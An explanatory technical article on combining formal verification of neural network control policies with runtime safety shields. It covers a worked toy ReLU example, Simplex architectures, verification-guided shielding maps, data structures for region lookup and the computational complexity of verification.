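# Combining formal verification with runtime shields for neural policies: scalability, soundness and over-caution

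## What a verifier proves and what a runtime shield does

A policy here is a neural network that controls a machine by choosing an action at every time step based on the current input, such as a set of sensor readings. Such policies steer robots through rooms and give turning advice to aircraft. Engineers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which they let the network act in a simulator, score the results, and adjust the network's weights to raise the score. This improves behaviour on average but doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave on any particular input.

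Formal verification analyses the finished network before deployment and proves that its actions are acceptable for every input in some region. A runtime shield is a second program that checks each action the network chooses and replaces the unsafe ones, without analysing the network itself. The two methods combine naturally, with the shield covering the inputs for which safety can't be proved. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) combines them for robot navigation, and several of the examples below come from its test environments.

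### The verification question

Verification starts from a property, a requirement of the form "for every input in this set, the output avoids that set". In Particle World, a simulated two-dimensional arena that Corsi and colleagues use, an agent has four distance sensors and moves left, right, up or down. One property is that the agent must not move right by more than the free distance on that side. This must hold for every combination of the network's eight inputs (four distances, the agent's position and the target's position). There are infinitely many combinations, so testing cannot cover them all.

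A verifier is a program that takes a network N, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and checks whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. By convention, Q describes the *unwanted* behaviour. If the verifier finds such an input, it reports SAT, for "satisfiable", and supplies the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves that the unwanted behaviour never occurs anywhere in the region that P describes. A query can also time out, which happened after three hours in the setup used by Corsi and colleagues. A timeout doesn't settle whether such an input exists, so anyone who wants a guarantee must treat the region as unsafe.

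### A network small enough to check by hand

Take an invented policy for a robot that can only move forward. Its inputs are d, the free distance ahead, and g, the distance to the goal, both between 0 and 1. Its output y is the length of the next step. In between sit two ReLU units (rectified linear units), which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into 0:

- h₁ = ReLU(g)
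- h₂ = ReLU(g − d)
- y = 0.9·h₁ − 0.8·h₂

The policy aims for the goal and shortens its step when an obstacle is closer than the goal. The unwanted behaviour Q is y > d, a step longer than the free distance. (Strictly, Q should mention outputs only; letting the network hand d through as a second output takes care of that.)

We first let P allow every input. The network becomes a linear formula once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, so two units give at most four cases. Here g is never negative, so h₁ always equals g and only h₂ needs to be split into active and inactive cases.

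If g ≤ d, then h₂ = 0 and y = 0.9g, which cannot exceed d. If g > d, then y = 0.9g − 0.8(g − d) = 0.1g + 0.8d, and this exceeds d exactly when g > 2d. So the answer is SAT. One counterexample is d = 0.1 and g = 0.8. The units then take the values 0.8 and 0.7, the output is 0.72 − 0.56 = 0.16, and the robot drives 0.16 into a gap of 0.1.

If we narrow P to inputs with d ≥ 0.5, a violation would need g > 2d ≥ 1, which is impossible because g never exceeds 1. The verifier therefore returns UNSAT, which proves the policy safe on that half of the input square and makes it a certified region. The other half stays uncertified, although the policy is safe in much of it too. The safe inputs are those with g ≤ 2d, which make up three quarters of the square.

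Serious verifiers do the same thing with many more cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLU units can break into 2ⁿ linear subproblems. They studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Their algorithm splits a unit only when it has to, and in practice many units, like h₁, never need splitting. They used it to prove, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The worst case is still exponential, since the problem is NP-complete.

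### Sound, complete, and approximately right

Propagating ranges through the toy network takes less computation than splitting it into cases. For d between 0.5 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.4 and 0.9. Since d may be as small as 0.5, these ranges cannot rule out y > d, and the method fails to verify a region that the case split has just proved safe. A step of 0.9 does occur in this region, but only at d = 1, where it is harmless, and the ranges don't record which step goes with which distance.

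The ranges describe an over-approximation, a set that contains every pair of distance and step the policy can produce, along with many it cannot. If this set avoids the unwanted set, so does the policy, but if the two overlap, the check is inconclusive. The same arithmetic does succeed on the smaller region d ≥ 0.9, because y ≤ 0.9 ≤ d. That strip is an under-approximation of the safe inputs, meaning it contains only safe inputs but may miss others. It covers a tenth of the square, while three quarters of the square is safe. Cutting the square into smaller boxes would recover more of the safe inputs but would require more queries.

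A method is sound if whatever it declares safe is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Case splitting is both sound and complete, while the range method is sound but incomplete. Searching for counterexamples by trial and error is quick and often useful, but failing to find one does not prove safety. Anderson (2023) writes in *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* that methods that look for violations offer no certainty, while methods that look for proofs either raise false alarms or scale badly.

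A verifier combined with a shield must be sound, but it doesn't have to be complete. An incomplete verifier leaves more of the input space to the shield, which takes more time and may reduce performance. With an unsound verifier, the shield can be switched off in regions where the robot needs it.

### What a shield does

A shield is a runtime component that checks the policy's proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. A shield behind the toy policy would compare the proposed step with d. At d = 0.1 and g = 0.8, the proposed step of 0.16 exceeds 0.1, so the shield returns a step that passes the test, such as 0.1 or no step at all. At d = 0.6 and g = 0.8, the proposed step of 0.56 passes, so the shield returns it unchanged.

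Comparing one step with one distance is enough only because this robot can stop at will, which most machines cannot do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A shield for that car has to intervene while there is still room to brake, and must keep the car within an invariant set, meaning a set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely. This requires a model of how the surroundings respond to actions.

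*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this planning with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, the outflow is zero to one litre per second, and the valve cannot be switched again for three seconds after each switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six litres could arrive before the valve can be closed. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game with 602 states, in which the environment makes the worst moves that the model allows. The shield permits an action only if it can still prevent violations forever, whatever the environment does next. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that meets this condition.

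### From Simplex to shielded learning

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. In the 1990s, engineers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute wanted to upgrade the control software of factories and weapons systems without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented their solution, the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted safety controller can run alongside the new and possibly faulty one. The engineers demonstrated it on a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the application software without making the balancing worse.

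Simplex usually has a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program, checks in a single pass that its output is in order, and falls back on the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. The result is always correct and usually fast. The Boeing 777 follows the same pattern, with a sophisticated flight controller backed by a second one built on the well-understood control laws of the 747.

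A related design has saved pilots' lives. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived. The automatic ground-collision system rolled it level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class that system, Simplex and shields together as "run time assurance". In all three, a monitor can override an unverified controller.

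The word "shield" came from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed generating a shield automatically from a short list of critical properties, for circuits too complex to verify. For a traffic-light controller, the list might say that two crossing roads never both have green, and that both get red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The construction does not use the controller's inner workings, so its difficulty depends on the properties and not on the size of the design, which is why it can succeed where verification fails. They also required minimum interference, meaning that the shield should change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

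Alshiekh and colleagues applied this to reinforcement learning in two ways. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield corrects the learner's choice afterward, so it also works for a policy that will not be trained again. Later work has mostly loosened the requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn the model of the environment from data and accept a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model of a grid world automatically, so the user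 doesn't have to write or even inspect it.

### What each lacks alone

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for Particle World and selected the five best. These reached the target in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and 100 random trials produced no collisions. The verifier still returned SAT for all five. Longer testing would probably have revealed the problem too, because the same policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 percent without the shield in the runs that measured its effect. If those are rates per trial, a policy with a rate of 0.41 percent would complete 100 trials without a collision about two-thirds of the time.

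When a verifier finds a policy unsafe, it returns a counterexample but no alternative action. None of the hundreds of policies that the team analysed was safe over the whole input domain, so discarding the unsafe ones would have left none.

With a shield in place, collisions fell to zero, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computation time as without it. The system consulted the shield at every time step (an activation rate of 100 percent), and the shield replaced the action in between 5 and 11 percent of steps (the override rate). The increase in computation time may not be typical, because the policy was tiny (two hidden layers of 16 units) and the shield carried 1,000 logical formulas. In a second navigation task, the full shield multiplied computation time by less than five.

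The replacement action is also not necessarily a good one. In the basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield makes an "arbitrary but fixed" choice among the safe actions, so a robot that may not turn left could turn right when waiting would have been better. They suggest that the policy submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. This helps if the policy still ranks the other actions sensibly when its first choice is dangerous.

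Using proofs to decide where the shield can stay off addresses the waste directly, but it runs into three difficulties. The first is that finding the safe regions takes work that grows steeply with the number of inputs, and the machine must still look up which region it is in at run time.

A proof about the network covers a single decision, whereas a shield protects a whole sequence of events under a model of the environment, so combining them does not necessarily give a valid joint guarantee. The verified properties may also fall short of what people mean by safety. In the second navigation task of Corsi and colleagues, an obstacle can stand between two beams of the robot's distance sensor, so a policy that satisfies every stated property can still hit it.

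The last is excess caution. Every approximation has to err towards calling things unsafe, and the errors add up. Range arithmetic certified a tenth of the toy policy's inputs when three quarters were safe. Shields err in the same direction, and people may not tolerate this. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

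## Using a map of verified regions to switch the shield on and off

A shield that runs at every time step mostly checks actions that are already safe. Corsi and colleagues avoid some of this work with a method they call verification-guided shielding. Before deployment, they prepare a map of the policy's input space that marks the regions where a verifier has proved the policy safe. At every time step, the robot looks up its current input on the map and runs the shield only if the input lies outside these regions.

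### Building the map

The toy policy from the previous section is simple enough that we can follow it through the whole procedure. Its step is too long exactly when g > 2d, where d is the free distance and g is the distance to the goal.

The procedure starts with the trained network, the property and a box that contains every possible input. An algorithm splits this box into smaller boxes and draws sample inputs to estimate which boxes are safe. It returns one list of boxes that look safe and another of the rest. Suppose it cuts the toy policy's square into 16 equal boxes. Ten contain only safe inputs, two are unsafe almost everywhere, and four are mixed.

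If a quarter of a box is unsafe, as in two of the mixed boxes here, ten random samples will all miss the unsafe part about 6 percent of the time. The next step therefore checks every box that looks safe with Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex. If Marabou returns UNSAT, the box is certified by proof. If it finds a counterexample or gives no answer, the box remains uncertified.

Small boxes make these queries easier. For example, in the box with d above 0.75 and g below 0.25, g − d is always negative, so the second ReLU unit is inactive and the verifier has no cases to split. The queries are also independent, so they can run in parallel. Corsi and colleagues had 160 CPUs for the offline work. For the toy policy, Marabou would certify all ten safe boxes, which make up 62.5 percent of the square. The policy is actually safe in 75 percent of the square, and the safe 12.5 percent that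 Marabou would not certify lies inside the mixed boxes.

The third step, clustering, groups neighbouring uncertified boxes into fewer, larger regions. These regions have to cover every uncertified box. They may also cover some certified ones, which adds computing time but doesn't endanger the robot. The toy policy has six uncertified boxes. Four form a column at the left edge of the square, where d is below 0.25, and the other two are at the top of the next column. Two rectangles cover these six boxes exactly. A single rectangle covering everything with d below 0.5 would also work, but it would include two certified boxes and raise the share of the square treated as uncertified from 37.5 to 50 percent.

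The fourth step is to write the regions as a logical formula and simplify it with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Six boxes with four bounds each make 24 inequalities, which Z3 reduces to three. The finished map is the simplified formula "d < 0.25, or d < 0.5 and g > 0.5".

At run time the robot checks the formula before each action. At d = 0.6 and g = 0.8 the formula is false, so the robot carries out the policy's action directly. At d = 0.1 and g = 0.8 it is true, so the robot sends the action to the shield, which shortens the step. The formula is also true at d = 0.2 and g = 0.1, although the policy is safe there. The shield then checks a step of 0.09 and returns it unchanged.

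The map is valid only for the network that was verified. If engineers retrain the policy, the old proofs no longer apply and they have to rebuild the map. They can keep the same shield because it doesn't depend on the network.

### What a call to the shield involves

How much computation the map can save depends on how much each call to the shield takes. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the type of shield that this pipeline uses. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for requirements about sequences of events, such as "never turn left twice in a row". This type of shield works directly with numbers such as distances and speeds. Older shields could only handle requirements built from true-or-false statements, so someone had to translate the numbers into such statements by hand.

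In one of their examples, the input x and the output y are integers. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step. If x is 10 or more, y must not exceed x. Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next, where the controller proposes y = 11. The shield receives the input and the proposal, detects that 11 exceeds 10, and computes a replacement. The previous input requires y to be above 9 and the current input requires it to be at most 10, so the replacement must be 10.

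The shield finds such values by calling a solver while the machine is running. On 13 test specifications, Rodríguez and colleagues measured an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for an earlier method. The solver can also look for the safe value closest to the one the controller proposed, with little extra overhead.

A sixth of a millisecond is short for most machines, but these policies are so small that almost any safety check is slow by comparison. A Particle World network has 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four moves, so it needs about 450 multiplications per decision.

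### What the map saved

In Particle World, computation with the permanent shield took 31 to 40 times as long as a plain forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output). Corsi and colleagues used the map to reduce this to between 13 and 21.5 times, saving roughly half of the computing time.

These figures also limit how often the shield can have run. If a plain forward pass takes one unit of time, the permanent shield added 30 to 39 units and the map-guided shield added 12 to 20.5. If every shield call takes the same time, the activation rate falls from 100 percent without the map to at most 68 percent in the least favourable combination of these numbers (20.5 out of 30) and 31 percent in the most favourable (12 out of 39). The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because part of the added time goes into lookups and calls that end in a replacement take longer than calls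 that don't.

Either way, the shield was on far more often than necessary, since it had something to correct in only 5 to 11 percent of steps. A perfect map that took no time to consult would have activated it in just those steps, and computation would have taken about 2.5 to 5.3 times as long as a plain forward pass. Mixed boxes, merging and lookups account for the difference between that and the measured 13 to 21.5 times.

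The certified share of the input space is a poor predictor of how often the shield activates, because a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. If 90 percent of the space is certified but the robot spends most of its time in corridors, where obstacles are close on both sides, it may operate almost entirely in the other 10 percent.

Some features of the experiment, such as the size of its shield, limit how well its results apply elsewhere. If the time per call grows in proportion to the number of formulas in the shield, a shield with 100 formulas instead of 1,000 would have multiplied computation time by 4 to 5 without the map and by about 2 to 3 with it. Even this estimate may overstate the map's benefit, because a lookup takes the same time regardless of the shield's size. If the shield were fast enough, leaving it on permanently without the map would be faster.

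The second task, Mapless Navigation, uses a larger network with 9 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Its hidden layers need more than three times as many multiplications as those of a Particle World policy, which is probably one reason the permanent shield multiplied computation time by less than five here. The team skipped the Marabou proofs for this task, so its certified region is based on sampling alone, and the results measure computing time but don't demonstrate the formal guarantee. The timings also leave out the symbolic encoding because it was slower.

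### Finding the current input on the map

That last result comes from the size of the map, even though the encoding was supposed to make the map compact. Corsi and colleagues report about 60,000 unsafe boxes, and at every time step the robot has to check whether its current input lies in one of them.

The obvious way to look up an input is to go through the list of boxes. A box in eight dimensions has 16 bounds, so checking every box completely takes 960,000 comparisons. Most boxes can be ruled out after one or two, but even one comparison per box makes 60,000, over a hundred times the number of multiplications in the policy. The search can stop early if it finds a box that contains the input. A certified input is in none of the boxes, so the search has to go through the whole list, which makes lookups slowest in the steps where the map is supposed to save time.

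The list also takes up memory. At four bytes per number, 60,000 boxes need about 3.8 megabytes, while the network's weights fit into 2 kilobytes. This hardly matters on a desktop computer but can matter on a small onboard processor.

A simplified formula is shorter but not necessarily faster to evaluate. The symbolic step is most likely slow because a general-purpose solver does a lot of bookkeeping for each comparison, while a processor can scan a plain array of numbers very quickly.

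A decision tree is a better structure for searching. Each inner node compares one input with one threshold, for example "is d below 0.5?", and the answer determines which branch to follow. The leaf at the end of the path contains the result, here "shield on" or "shield off". Any partition made by repeatedly cutting boxes in two is already such a tree, with one node for each cut. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) points out that the lookup time is then the length of the longest path, which grows with the number of dimensions times the logarithm of the resolution.

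For eight inputs, each with a range divided into at most 32 pieces, the bound in *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* is 40 comparisons, compared with at least 60,000 for the list.

A tree makes the search fast, but it still needs a leaf for every box, so saving memory requires merging boxes.

### The price of merging

Two boxes of equal size that share a whole face merge into a larger box without loss. If they are offset in more than one direction, their bounding box (the smallest box that contains both) also includes space that belongs to neither. In the extreme case, where they touch only at a corner, the bounding box is twice as long as each of them in all d dimensions. Its volume is then 2^d times that of a single box, so the two boxes fill a fraction 2/2^d = 2^(1−d) of it. This fraction is 50 percent in two dimensions and 0.8 percent in eight,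 as in Particle World, where the remaining 99.2 percent may consist of certified inputs for which the shield now runs needlessly.

Longer chains of boxes fill even less of their bounding box. Ten boxes in a diagonal row fill 10 percent of it in two dimensions and a ten-millionth of it in eight. Such rows are common because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs usually runs at an angle to the axes, as the toy policy's boundary, g = 2d, does. Cutting the toy policy's square into 1,024 boxes instead of 16 raises the certified share from 62.5 to 73.4 percent, close to the true share of 75 percent, but leaves 272 uncertified boxes, whose edge forms a staircase along the boundary. A single bounding box around all of them again covers half the square, which cancels the gain from the finer cut.

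A program can avoid this by merging boxes only when they form an exact box together. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) does this for shields computed on a fine grid, where each cell holds the set of actions the shield allows there. The algorithm starts from one cell and extends it in one direction after another. An extension is legal if all the cells in it allow the same actions and it doesn't overlap a finished region or cut another region in two. The resulting shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

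Merging cells into larger regions greatly reduces how much the machine has to store. A shield that keeps a bouncing ball in motion shrank from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds. One for a voltage converter went from 136,800 to 571, and one for a random walk from 40,000 to 60. Half of the cells in the bouncing-ball grid describe a ball that has already stopped and are trivial to merge, but the other half also shrank by a factor of at least 240. Computing the shield still required the fine grid, because on a coarser one the method allows fewer actions or finds no safe action at all.

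Merging preserves whatever guarantee the original had but does not strengthen it. Brorholt and colleagues use simulation to determine which cells the system can reach from which others, so their shields depend on sampling. They observed no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials.

Exact merging should be harder for a policy with eight inputs, because two boxes fit together only if they agree in seven of their eight ranges, and each further input adds a range that can differ. On the toy policy's finer grid, exact merging turns the 272 boxes into 16 rectangles, one for each column of the staircase, but the single comparison g > 2d would describe the region better.

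### Boundaries that don't follow the axes

One way to get rid of the staircase is to change the coordinates. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, does this for a satellite that has to avoid round obstacles. In ordinary x and y coordinates, the shield needed 176,400 cells. In polar coordinates, which give the angle and the distance from the centre, the satellite's orbits and the edge of the central obstacle become straight lines along the grid. This reduced the shield to 27,300 cells and the computation time from 2 minutes and 41 seconds to 10 seconds. When the shield was represented as a decision tree, the change of coordinates reduced it from 4,913 nodes to 544.

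For the bouncing ball, the paper replaces height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight. This reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the tree from 940 nodes to 49. The comparison is approximate because the researchers chose the grid sizes by eye to make the shields look similar. Finding these coordinates also took some knowledge of physics. For a pole balancing on a cart, they knew of no suitable quantity, so they first computed a rough shield and fitted a curve to its boundary. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400.

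A neural policy has no conserved energy to exploit, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. If the property is also linear, the boundary of the unsafe region consists of flat segments, most of them tilted relative to the input axes. A tree can follow these segments if its nodes compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold, such as g − 2d with 0, instead of single inputs.

*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier et al., 2020) tested both kinds of tree on ten controllers that other programs had computed as large tables. Its method grows each tree until it reproduces every entry in the table, rather than tolerating some errors as ordinary machine learning does, so the controller's guarantee still holds. In one example, a controller for heating ten rooms, the table has 26,244 entries, the tree with one input per node has 8,649 leaves, and a tree with tilted cuts has 67.

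Decision diagrams save space in another way, by storing a repeated subtree once and letting several branches lead to it. The classical version, the binary decision diagram, breaks every number into bits and makes one decision per bit. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, keep whole comparisons such as "temperature at most 19" as decisions while still sharing subtrees. The following table compares their results with those of Ashok and colleagues. It counts leaves for the trees and decision nodes for the diagrams, which are comparable because a tree has just one more leaf than it has decision nodes. The tilted cuts in the table come from logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups of points with a flat boundary.

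| Controller | Table entries | Tree, one input per node | Tree, tilted cuts | Predicate decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-room heating | 26,244 | 8,649 | 74 | 344 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 392 | 476 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 1,877 | 3,158 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 4,477 | 2,350 |
| Truck and trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | unfinished after 3 hours | not tested |
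| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | 407,523 | not tested |

No format is the smallest for every controller. Across 25 controllers, Chakraborty and colleagues found that ordinary trees were on average 73 percent smaller than binary decision diagrams and that their own diagrams were 77 percent smaller. An older comparison, *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis* (2018), also found that the tree was smaller than the binary diagram in 925 of 976 cases. But the truck and trailer controller takes 338,389 nodes as a tree and only 10,574 as a binary diagram. No format works well for the aircraft. Its tree has more than one leaf for every five table entries, and its binary diagram, with 769,098 nodes, is not much smaller than the tree.

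For a map with 60,000 boxes and eight inputs, the ten-room controller is the closest comparison in number of dimensions. It is also the case where the choice of format matters most. A plain tree reduces its size by only a factor of three, while tilted cuts reduce it by a factor of more than 350. Either result is possible for a policy's map, but the map has the advantage of storing only a yes or no for each region, whereas these controllers store a choice among several actions.

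Several actions are often safe in the same state, and Ashok and colleagues used this freedom to obtain their smallest trees. Their program picks the most common safe action among the states it is processing, which cut the cruise-control tree from 494 leaves to 2. On a map for a shield, "on" is acceptable everywhere and "off" only in certified boxes, so the same rule would always pick "on" and produce a single-leaf tree that keeps the shield on permanently. A useful program would have to balance the size of the tree against the activation rate. It could estimate that rate from recorded runs of the policy, and mark certified boxes "on" only where the robot rarely goes.

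## Why finding every safe region gets harder with each input

The toy policy's map had only 16 boxes because the policy has two inputs and we cut each into four pieces. With eight inputs, as in Particle World, the same cuts give 4⁸ = 65,536 boxes. A grid with cells of side 0.1 has 100 cells in two dimensions, 10⁸ in eight and 10²² in 22. If a verifier needed a millisecond per cell, the 160 CPUs that Corsi and colleagues used would finish the eight-dimensional grid in about ten minutes and the 22-dimensional one in two billion years.

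A good algorithm doesn't visit every cell. How much it can save depends on what we want to know about the network.

### Existence, volume and location

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, separate three problems: whether any input violates the property, how many inputs do, and which inputs are safe. An ordinary verifier solves only the first, so it returns SAT both for a policy with one small flaw and for a policy with flaws everywhere. Building a map that switches a shield on and off requires solving the third.

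Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that the existence problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is quick to confirm once we know which ReLU units are active, because the network is then linear and linear programming finds the offending input. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm.

The usual way to show the second part is to encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. No known algorithm does this quickly for all lists. If true is 1 and false is 0, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 for the one assignment that breaks the example clause (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 for the other seven. A network with one such unit per clause can count the broken clauses by summing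 the units' outputs.

The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle. Two more units per letter detect fractions by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If we define the unwanted outcome as both sums being zero, the counterexamples are exactly the puzzle's solutions. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every puzzle quickly.

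Counting the violating inputs is even harder than finding one. In the network above, each solution of the puzzle is one violating input, so counting the violations (on inputs rounded to some fixed precision) also counts the solutions. Problems at least as hard as counting these solutions are called #P-hard, and Marzari's group proved in an earlier paper that counting a network's violations is #P-hard. Counting can be hard even when finding a single solution is easy, as with puzzles that have two letters per clause.

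Approximating the count doesn't help in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues point out that no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the truth, unless P = NP. Such a count would be zero when there are no violations and positive otherwise, so computing it would also solve the existence problem. Sampling avoids this problem by allowing an absolute error, say one percentage point of the input space, and a small chance of being wrong.

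Listing the safe regions is at least as hard as counting, since anyone who has the list can add up the volumes. The list can also be too long to write down. For example, a network with 20 inputs and 40 hidden units can compute the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all its inputs. If an output of at most 0.1 counts as safe, the safe set consists of one small region at each of the 2²⁰ corners of the input space, which makes more than a million separate regions. If each region needs its own entry, no better algorithm can shorten the list.

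These results all concern the worst network of a given size, so they don't predict how long a verifier will take on any particular policy. Even some networks built with the 3-SAT construction are manageable in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes 100 puzzles encoded this way, with 2 to 100 letters, that are included in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026.

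Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that it takes more work to verify but gives the same output for every input. It replaces units that are always active or always inactive with units that switch between the two.

### Most of the work is at the boundary

Marzari and colleagues describe an exact recursive procedure for finding all the safe regions. A complete verifier checks whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe point, and the procedure cuts the box in half if it contains both. When the recursion stops, every remaining box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Each step requires solving an NP-complete problem, but the number of steps is usually the bigger concern.

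On the toy policy, the recursion never stops unless we set a smallest box size, because the boundary g = 2d is a slanted line and some boxes will straddle it however small they get. On a grid with N cells along each axis, the line passes through N of the N² boxes, which is 4 of 16 or 32 of 1,024. The other boxes lie entirely on one side of the line, so an adaptive method can leave them large.

With n inputs and N boxes along each axis, a slanted flat boundary across the whole domain passes through roughly Nⁿ⁻¹ boxes. Adaptive splitting therefore reduces the number of boxes by a factor of about N. At a side length of 0.1, this leaves 10⁷ boxes instead of 10⁸ in eight dimensions, and 10²¹ instead of 10²² in 22. These boxes make up around a tenth of the volume. To halve that share, we have to halve the side length, which doubles the number of boundary boxes in two dimensions and multiplies it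 by 128 in eight.

The estimate assumes that the boundary depends on every input. If six of a policy's eight inputs did not affect whether the action is safe, there would be no need to cut along them, and the map would be no bigger than the toy policy's. Real policies fall between these extremes, and a good splitting method is designed to detect which inputs matter in each part of the space.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

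Modern verifiers rely on a better version of the range arithmetic from the first section. That method failed on the toy policy for d between 0.5 and 1, although the policy is safe there. We can redo the calculation with the margin m = d − y, the free distance that remains after the step. Since y = 0.9g − 0.8h₂, the margin is

m = d − 0.9g + 0.8h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(g − d).

Range arithmetic takes the worst value of each term separately and gets 0.5 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.4. A negative result proves nothing.

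Linear bound propagation keeps the inputs in the formula and replaces the ReLU unit by straight lines. Call the unit's input z = g − d. In this region z lies between −1 and 0.5. Over that range, ReLU(z) is never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and never above the line (z + 1)/3, which joins its two end points. Here h₂ increases the margin, so we need the lower line:

m ≥ d − 0.9g + 0.8α(g − d).

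With α = 0 the worst case is −0.4 again. With α = 1 the right-hand side becomes 0.2d − 0.1g, whose smallest value in the region is 0, at d = 0.5 and g = 1. So the step never exceeds the free distance, and a single pass proves this without checking cases separately. The bound improves because it keeps g and d together.

A real network has many units. The verifier works backward from the output, replacing each layer in turn with lines until only the inputs are left. It can set a slope for every unit that switches. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks.

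### Splitting what one pass can't prove

Sometimes no slope gives a tight enough bound. Suppose the robot must also never move backward by more than 0.1, so that y < −0.1 is unwanted. The toy policy satisfies this because its output is never negative. But h₂ now enters with a minus sign, so we need its upper line, whose slope is fixed. Over the whole square, z runs from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2 and the bound is y ≥ 0.5g + 0.4d − 0.4. At d = g = 0 this bound is −0.4, which is below −0.1, so the check is inconclusive.

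Branch and bound is the standard remedy. The verifier splits the problem into parts and computes a new bound for each. It discards the parts it can prove safe, stops if it finds a counterexample, and splits the rest again.

One way is to split on a neuron, using the case split from the first section. This gives two formulas, y = 0.9g and y = 0.1g + 0.8d. Neither is ever negative, so two parts are enough.

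The other way is to split on the inputs. When we cut the square into quarters, three of them pass. The quarter where d and g are both below 0.5 has a bound of −0.2, so we cut it into quarters again, and all four pass (the worst bound is exactly −0.1). The proof takes seven boxes. If we had required y ≥ 0 with no tolerance, the corner box would have failed at every size, because its bound is always −0.4 times its side length. Splitting on inputs therefore needs some margin between the policy's behaviour and the limit, whereas splitting on all the neurons that switch always ends with an exact answer.

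Splitting on inputs has an advantage over splitting on neurons when there are few inputs. Smaller boxes fix many neurons at once as active or inactive and tighten the linear bounds on the rest. But halving the range of each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for five inputs, 256 for eight and about four million for 22. This is infeasible for an image with 3,072 pixel values, so the verifier has to split on neurons instead. The verifier PyRAT splits on the inputs of smaller networks and on the neurons of larger ones, while CORA, another verifier, splits on both at once.

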